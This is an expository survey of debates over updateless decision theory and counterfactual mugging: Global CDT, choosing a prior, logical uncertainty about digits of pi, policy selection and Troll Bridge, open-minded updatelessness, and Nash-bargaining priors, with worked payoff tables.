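MacAskill thinks FDT's defenders confuse which act is right with which way of deciding is best to have. In chess, checkmate determines who has won, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will usually lose. She does better with rules such as not bringing her queen out too early. Similarly, the best way of deciding may sometimes lead to a wrong act.

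He proposes "Global CDT", which applies the causal standard separately to acts, dispositions, rules and anything else we might assess. It may be best to be the sort of person who cooperates, because others can tell and will treat such people better, even if defecting is the right act on a particular occasion. These verdicts don't contradict each other, since one is about the person and the other about the act. Before the coin toss, a causalist can therefore want to be disposed to pay and still believe that paying would be a mistake.

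Once the agent knows that the coin landed tails, Global CDT no longer favours even the disposition to pay, because it would cost her $100 and gain her nothing. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* makes a similar objection, and concludes that Global CDT can't help someone who didn't anticipate the problem. MacAskill could accept this, because he doesn't think that the agent should pay.

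Demski grants that acts and dispositions differ but doesn't think this answers the argument. In his view, the best way of deciding should select the best policy, and the best policy should consist of the best acts. A theory on which a disposition is good but the acts that come from it are wrong gives an agent conflicting advice about what to be and what to do. MacAskill replies that we already live with such conflicts. A utilitarian may do more good by keeping promises without calculating the consequences, even though keeping some of them will do more harm than good.

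Schwarz suggests that someone designing an agent for a world like ours could get the benefits another way, by keeping CDT and changing what the agent wants. A proud person who would rather be ruined than give in to a blackmailer has a causal reason to refuse, and blackmailers will learn to avoid him. Schwarz admits such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but says this hardly ever matters in practice. Barnett agrees that a designer may ignore problems an agent will never face, but thinks a theory of ideal rationality has to give the right answer in those problems too.

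An agent who pays only because she committed herself to paying, cares about other worlds or thinks she may be a simulation can still follow CDT or EDT, and she needs only the assumptions behind that reason. An agent who pays without any of these reasons must reject Guaranteed Payoffs and hold that a possibility she knows to be false can still count in favour of an act. Unless she can point to a relevant difference between losing $100 and losing her life, she must also take the box with the bomb.

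A person who refuses to pay the predictor must accept that a fully rational agent may have good reason to become less rational, and may foresee that she will do worse than someone with the same information and desires. If she judges acts only by what they can still bring about, and cares only about her own money and survival, she must also refuse to pay the driver who saved her life, which means he would probably have left her in the desert. If she uses Gauthier's test, she can pay the driver and refuse the predictor, but then she can't claim to follow the rule she would have chosen before the toss.

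Schwarz says that neither side in the blackmail case can prove its verdict from neutral premises, and the same seems true of whether to pay the $100. Those who favor paying must also explain what someone should do if she never thought about such bets until after the coin had landed, and so has no earlier plan to keep to. If they think she should still do what would have been best beforehand, they must say how far back "beforehand" is and how much she is supposed to have known then.

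## From which state of uncertainty should the policy be chosen?

Under an updateless theory, the loser of the coin toss pays because her prior gave each side of the coin a probability of one half. If her prior had made tails likely enough, her best policy would have been to refuse. Let $q$ be the prior probability of tails, the losing side. The policy of paying brings in \$10,000 with probability $1-q$ and costs \$100 with probability $q$, so it is better than refusing when

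$$10{,}000(1-q) > 100q$$

This holds when $q$ is below 10,000/10,100, or about 0.990.

| Prior probability of tails | Expected value of the policy of paying |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | $4,950 |
| 0.9 | $910 |
| 0.99 | $1 |
| 0.995 | −$49.50 |
| 1 | −$100 |

Whether she should pay therefore depends on when she stopped updating. Suppose a friend glimpsed the coin before the predictor arrived and told her it had landed tails, and her prior includes this report. If the friend is right 95% of the time, she still pays, because the policy of paying has an expected value of $405. If the friend is right 99.5% of the time, she refuses. If her prior also includes the predictor's announcement, she gives tails a probability of 1 and chooses as an ordinary updating agent would.

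### At birth, by reconstruction or from today

The prior could be whatever the agent believed when she came into existence. That makes some sense for a computer program, since its designers can write a prior into it, but less sense for a person, who is born with no beliefs about coins or predictors.

An adult could instead try to reconstruct the prior she would have had without what she has learned. Meacham's theory requires something like this, because it refers to an agent's initial probabilities. Koundouri, Pittis and Samartzis (2023), in *Counterfactual Priors*, describe such a reconstruction for Ellsberg's urn of 90 balls. The bettor is told that 30 balls are red when she first hears of the urn, so she never had beliefs about it without that information. They invite her to imagine a time when the number of red balls was still open. With nothing to distinguish the three colours, she gives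 each a probability of 1/3, and then conditions on what she knows. An updateless agent could use the same method but leave out some of the conditioning.

She would have to decide what to leave out. The loser of the toss is supposed to set aside the fact that the coin landed tails, but not that coins are usually fair or that this predictor is reliable, although she learned those things from experience too. Even if she set aside everything, she would still have to choose how to divide up the possibilities. The figure of 1/3 comes from treating the three colours as the basic possibilities, and someone who started with "red" and "not red" would get 1/2.

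The least demanding option is for an agent to keep its present beliefs and be updateless only about what it learns from now on, so it doesn't have to reconstruct a prior. But an agent that adopts this rule a minute before the toss will pay if the coin lands tails, while one that adopts it a minute after hearing "tails" will refuse.

Demski doubts that an agent could face the predictor without any relevant past. Someone who had learned nothing could not know that the coin was fair or the predictor accurate. In a truly isolated case, he thinks any behaviour would be as reasonable as any other. Real agents have evolved or been built, and they learned to reason by dealing with similar problems. He regards this earlier learning as a kind of thinking ahead. We also think ahead when we discuss the case, and we can see that paying is the better policy on average.

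One critic answered that a person can learn about the predictor from reliable witnesses without ever having considered what to do. The critic also repeated the familiar objection that the average already counts the winnings on heads. Demski explains how an agent could have a sensible prior for this problem, but not why she should keep using it once she knows more.

### Lizards in the prior

An agent who has to learn what kind of world she lives in needs a broad prior that gives some probability to many strange worlds. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Demski argues that this creates a problem for updateless agents in particular. He imagines an agent whose prior gave her an even chance of being on Earth or in Lizard World. The lizards admire agents who update and richly reward anyone whose policy is to behave like one.

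Suppose the predictor is certain to visit her if she is on Earth. The policy of paying is then worth 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475. If the lizards' reward for being someone who would refuse is more than $4,950, her best policy is to refuse. This holds even though she can see that she is on Earth, because she chose the policy from a prior in which she might not have been. If Lizard World is less probable, a large enough reward still makes refusing the best policy. At one chance in a million, $5 billion would be enough.

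Wei Dai replied that ordinary Bayesians have a similar problem. A Bayesian might give a high prior to a God who rewards people after death for never eating apples, and so never eat one. Demski agreed, but thinks updateless agents are worse off because they have this problem and must also take Lizard World into account, which an agent who updates can dismiss after looking around. Another reader pointed out that for every world that rewards a policy there may be one that punishes it, in which case their effects would cancel out. Demski conceded that he had overstated his case. He still expects that an updateless agent will often respond more to worlds it is not in than to what it knows about its own, unless someone designs the prior to prevent this.

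### A digit of pi

*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (Nesov, 2009) makes Nesov's original problem harder by replacing the coin with a digit of pi. Someone who has not calculated the digit may be just as unsure of it as of a coin toss, but the digit could not have been different, whereas the coin could have landed the other way. The predictor tells the agent that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and, because 8 is even, asks her for $100. If the digit had been odd, the predictor would have given her $10,000, provided she would have paid on an even digit. Before she knew the digit, paying had an expected value of $4,950, as with the coin. Once she has checked the digit, she knows that the case in which she wins was always impossible.

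The predictor also has to work out what she would do in an impossible case. Suppose it plays the same game with the next digit, which is 5, so she wins if the predictor concludes that she would have paid on an even digit. If she is a program and the predictor simply runs her, she will calculate that the digit is 5. She could then win without any risk by following the rule "pay only if the digit is odd". Nesov's predictor prevents this by finding the part of the program that determines whether the digit is odd, replacing its answer with "no", and running the rest. The rule then leads her to refuse, so she gets nothing.

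Dai objected that there is no objective answer to what a program would do if 5 were even. The result depends on how the predictor chooses to work, and an agent who knew the predictor's methods could rewrite itself to get the money. There is an objective answer to what the program would do if told that the digit was even, because the predictor can send it that message and observe the result. Dai also suggested a reason to pay that does not require caring about impossible worlds. An agent whose calculation returns "even" may be the altered copy inside the predictor's test, so it should not be sure that the digit is even. This resembles the argument that the loser of the coin toss may be a simulation, and both arguments work only for an agent who doubts what it seems to know.

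*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives an argument for paying even when there is no such doubt. Suppose a program must write a successor that will face Nesov's predictor. The program cannot calculate the digit, but the successor will be able to. Choosing whether the successor pays amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. A program that gives the two cases equal probability should take the bet. Its successor will then pay even if the digit's being even is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. To agree with the program that wrote it, the successor needs a "logical prior" over mathematical statements that stays fixed however much mathematics it learns.

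One reader questioned whether the comparison with a coin holds, because an agent who hears "tails" learns which of several possible worlds she is in, whereas an agent who calculates a digit learns which worlds were possible in the first place. The reader leaned towards refusing. Nobody had a satisfactory logical prior either. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes an attempt that scores a mathematical theory by the chance that it satisfies a randomly chosen test of consistency, so slightly inconsistent theories still get some weight. The attempt ran into trouble over what the agent would do if the digit were different, a question Dai had already raised.

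### Choosing a policy after a little thought

The right prior for Nesov's problem would leave the digit uncertain but include enough mathematics to compare the policies. A very early prior includes too little, because an agent who has barely begun to reason may not have worked out that an even chance of winning $10,000 outweighs an even chance of losing $100. But if she reasons long enough to be sure of such things, she may also have calculated the digit.

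Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposed stopping somewhere in between. His agent assigns probabilities to mathematical statements using a logical inductor, which works like a market where traders bet on the statements. The prices serve as probabilities, and they become more sensible the longer the market runs. The agent uses the early prices to choose a policy, and the policy can then use the later prices to choose an act. If the market runs for $n$ steps, the agent might choose the policy after $f(n) = \log n$ steps, which is about 14 when $n$ is a million.

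This agent pays Nesov's predictor if the digit is too hard to calculate in the early stage. It also takes one box from a Newcomb predictor with less computing power than the agent has. By the time it acts, it could work out what such a predictor did and take both boxes, but it chose its policy before it could do that. It refuses to pay after the letter about termites.

The method fails in a problem called Troll Bridge. Crossing the bridge is worth 10 and staying put is worth 5. The agent occasionally picks a policy at random to learn what different policies lead to. If it crosses during such an experiment, a troll blows up the bridge, and the outcome is worth 0. If the agent could prove that crossing leads to 0, it would cross only as an experiment, the troll would blow up the bridge, and crossing would lead to 0. By a result in logic called Löb's theorem, an agent that can establish this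 conditional can also prove outright that crossing leads to 0. It therefore stays put, although it could have crossed safely. Choosing the policy earlier only delays the discovery of the proof. The researcher Paul Christiano doubted the argument, and Demski agreed that it needed more checking.

Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick" because it works only if someone has chosen $f$ well. If $f$ grows more slowly, the agent can pay when the digit is easier to calculate, but it chooses its policies from cruder beliefs. Richard Ngo, another reader, asked whether an even earlier stage could decide how to use the early one. Martín Soto, who later worked on the problem with Demski, answered that extra stages help in some cases but leave the first choice to the least informed stage. He sees Demski's two dangers as updating on too little and updating on too much. To avoid both, an agent would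 have to know in advance which information to ignore. It would need either to think for a long time, by which point it would already have updated, or to start with a lucky prior.

Dai had considered a related question in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012). Suppose two parties with different goals build an AI together. They could fix the weight of each party's goals now, or let the AI fix the weights once it knows more of the relevant mathematics. Dai also asked whether they should bargain as though they knew even less than they do.

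### Learning or commitment

Soto concludes that being updateless does not solve most of the problems people hope it will, because agents gain both from learning and from committing before they learn. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Suppose that if only one swerves, the driver who goes straight gets 10 and the one who swerves gets −10. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if they crash, each gets −100. A driver who waits to see what the other does will never crash, but an opponent who knows this will go straight and make her swerve.

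She could avoid that by committing early. If she is 95% sure that the other driver will swerve, going straight is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 and swerving is worth −0.5, so she commits to going straight. If the other driver starts with the same opinion of her, he also commits to going straight, and they crash. Each chose the policy that was best according to their prior. Thinking more about the other driver might have prevented the crash, but each had a reason not to, because a driver who learns that her opponent has committed will want to give way.

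A defender can rightly answer that an updateless agent whose policy covers everything she might learn never needs to avoid information, because she can look at anything and then respond as the policy prescribes. But an agent with limited time is still working out her policy, and thinking is a way of learning. She cannot solve this problem by learning everything first and then deciding what to ignore, because that decision would depend on everything she had learned. Soto therefore thinks researchers should stop looking for a general solution and study which kinds of information are safe for agents like us to learn.

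### Revising the prior without fully updating

In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin start from the fact that real agents fail to think of some possibilities. Conditioning does not help, because it only redistributes probability among possibilities the agent already had in mind. They worry that an AI might commit itself early, to get ahead of others, and later think of something that would have changed its mind. Their proposal, open-minded updatelessness, is that the AI should then revise its prior to include the new possibility and work out which policy would have been best by the revised prior.

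In their example, an agent called Alice becomes aware that the predictor may be Crazy. To put figures on it, suppose that on heads a Crazy predictor would fine her $20,000 for being someone who pays on tails, instead of giving her $10,000. If Alice decides that her prior should have given this a probability of 0.4, a policy of paying is worth

$$0.5\,(0.6 \times 10{,}000 - 0.4 \times 20{,}000) - 0.5 \times 100 = -1{,}050$$

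and she refuses. At a probability of 0.1, the policy would be worth $3,450 and she would pay. In both cases she continues to give heads a probability of one half. In a later comment, one of the proposal's authors added that an agent may also revise her prior through philosophy, by changing her mind about how to set priors in general.

Demski goes further and considers letting the agent eventually accept every fact. Suppose the predictor returns every week, always on account of the same toss. On tails it asks the agent for $100 each time, and on heads it would have given her $10,000 for each week in which she would have paid on tails. The odds are the same every week, so a fully updateless agent pays forever. Demski expects many readers to feel foolish paying by the hundredth week. Dai does not mind this result.

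Under a rule that Demski calls Eventual Learning, the agent always acts on a prior from an earlier time, and that time moves forward without limit. For example, she might use the beliefs she had when half as many weeks had passed. If the predictor first tells her about tails in week 10, she pays through week 19 and stops in week 20, when the prior she acts on first includes the result. By then she has lost $1,000, and on heads she would have gained $100,000.

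In week 10, though, such an agent would want to bind herself to go on paying after week 19, so she has a reason to become more updateless than the rule allows. Demski answered that nobody had proved that updateless agents would keep their own decision theory either. *Understanding Trust*, which Demski and two colleagues wrote in 2025, sketches some results of this kind for several versions of the theory, but such results need assumptions. One reader argued that an agent's later choices may be correlated with facts that her earlier choices are not, so her earlier self would not trust her later self to choose freely. Demski replied that one could assume the correlations are the same. The reader found that hard to believe of a human who programs an AI and the vastly more powerful AI that acts a thousand years later.

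### Bargaining between possible worlds

One could also choose the prior by treating the possibilities as parties to a bargain. In Demski's example, a predictor will visit an agent five times on account of a single coin toss, and the agent has $500. She maximises the product of her final wealth under heads and her final wealth under tails, instead of averaging over the two. This is the Nash bargaining solution, a standard way to divide gains between two parties, where each gets $0 if they fail to agree.

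| Times she pays | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | **6,150,000** |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

She pays twice and then refuses. Demski admits that the bargain is artificial, because the tails side only loses by it. The bargain would have to be part of a larger agreement that also benefited that side.

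He developed the idea in *Geometric UDT* (2025) for an AI that has to learn what people value. Its designers think it equally likely that people value rainbows or puppies, and the AI will find out which within seconds. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Making whatever people turn out to value is worth 95 on average, while always making rainbows is worth only 50, so the updateless AI learns as it should.

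The result changes if people also care about what happens in worlds that never came about. People who value rainbows then want them even in the world where people value puppies, and those who value puppies likewise want them in both worlds. Always making rainbows is worth 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100, while making what people turn out to value is still worth 95, so the updateless AI makes rainbows even after discovering that people value puppies.

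Demski's solution takes what an updating agent would do as a baseline and chooses the policy that maximises the product of the two hypotheses' gains over it. In this example, no policy improves on the baseline under one hypothesis without doing worse under the other, so the AI makes what people turn out to value. Demski describes the result as replacing the agent's "honest" prior with a "fair" one. One weakness is that two hypotheses with exactly opposite values can never both gain, so the product is never above zero and the method no longer favours changes that would benefit all the other hypotheses.

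A reader objected that if people really care equally about both worlds, always making rainbows is the right answer. Demski agreed, but he takes the even split to describe uncertainty about what people want. In that case, an AI that ignores the evidence risks a disaster it could have avoided.

### Is there a correct prior?

Demski's proposals assume that an agent can be wrong about which prior to use. If designers could not tell which of two priors better represented human beliefs, but an AI could find out, they would surely want it to do so instead of sticking with an even mixture of the two. He concludes that we are in the same position as that AI, since we are still working out which prior we endorse.

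Dai is not sure that the prior is subjective, and in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) he doubted that updateless decision theory was on the right track. Nobody had found a workable way to be updateless about mathematics. The theory also assumes that an agent can inspect its own source code to work out which other agents will choose as it does, and people can't do that. Dai was also troubled by a case in which a population of mostly updateless agents includes a few causalists, and all of them are paired at random to play a single prisoner's dilemma. If nobody can tell which kind of agent they are facing, the causalists do better, so they have no obvious reason to become updateless.

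The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy replied that her own research, on the infra-Bayesian theory behind Aryal and colleagues' agents, had made progress on several of these problems and supported the intuition behind updateless choice. Dai remained sceptical, and said he would find an arbitrary choice of prior unsatisfying. Kosoy answered that the prior is plainly subjective. An agent tends to do well in the worlds its prior makes likely, and no prior is best in every world. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May 2026, still describes updateless decision theory as working well when the prior gives the problem a high probability, and as failing, in some senses, to learn.
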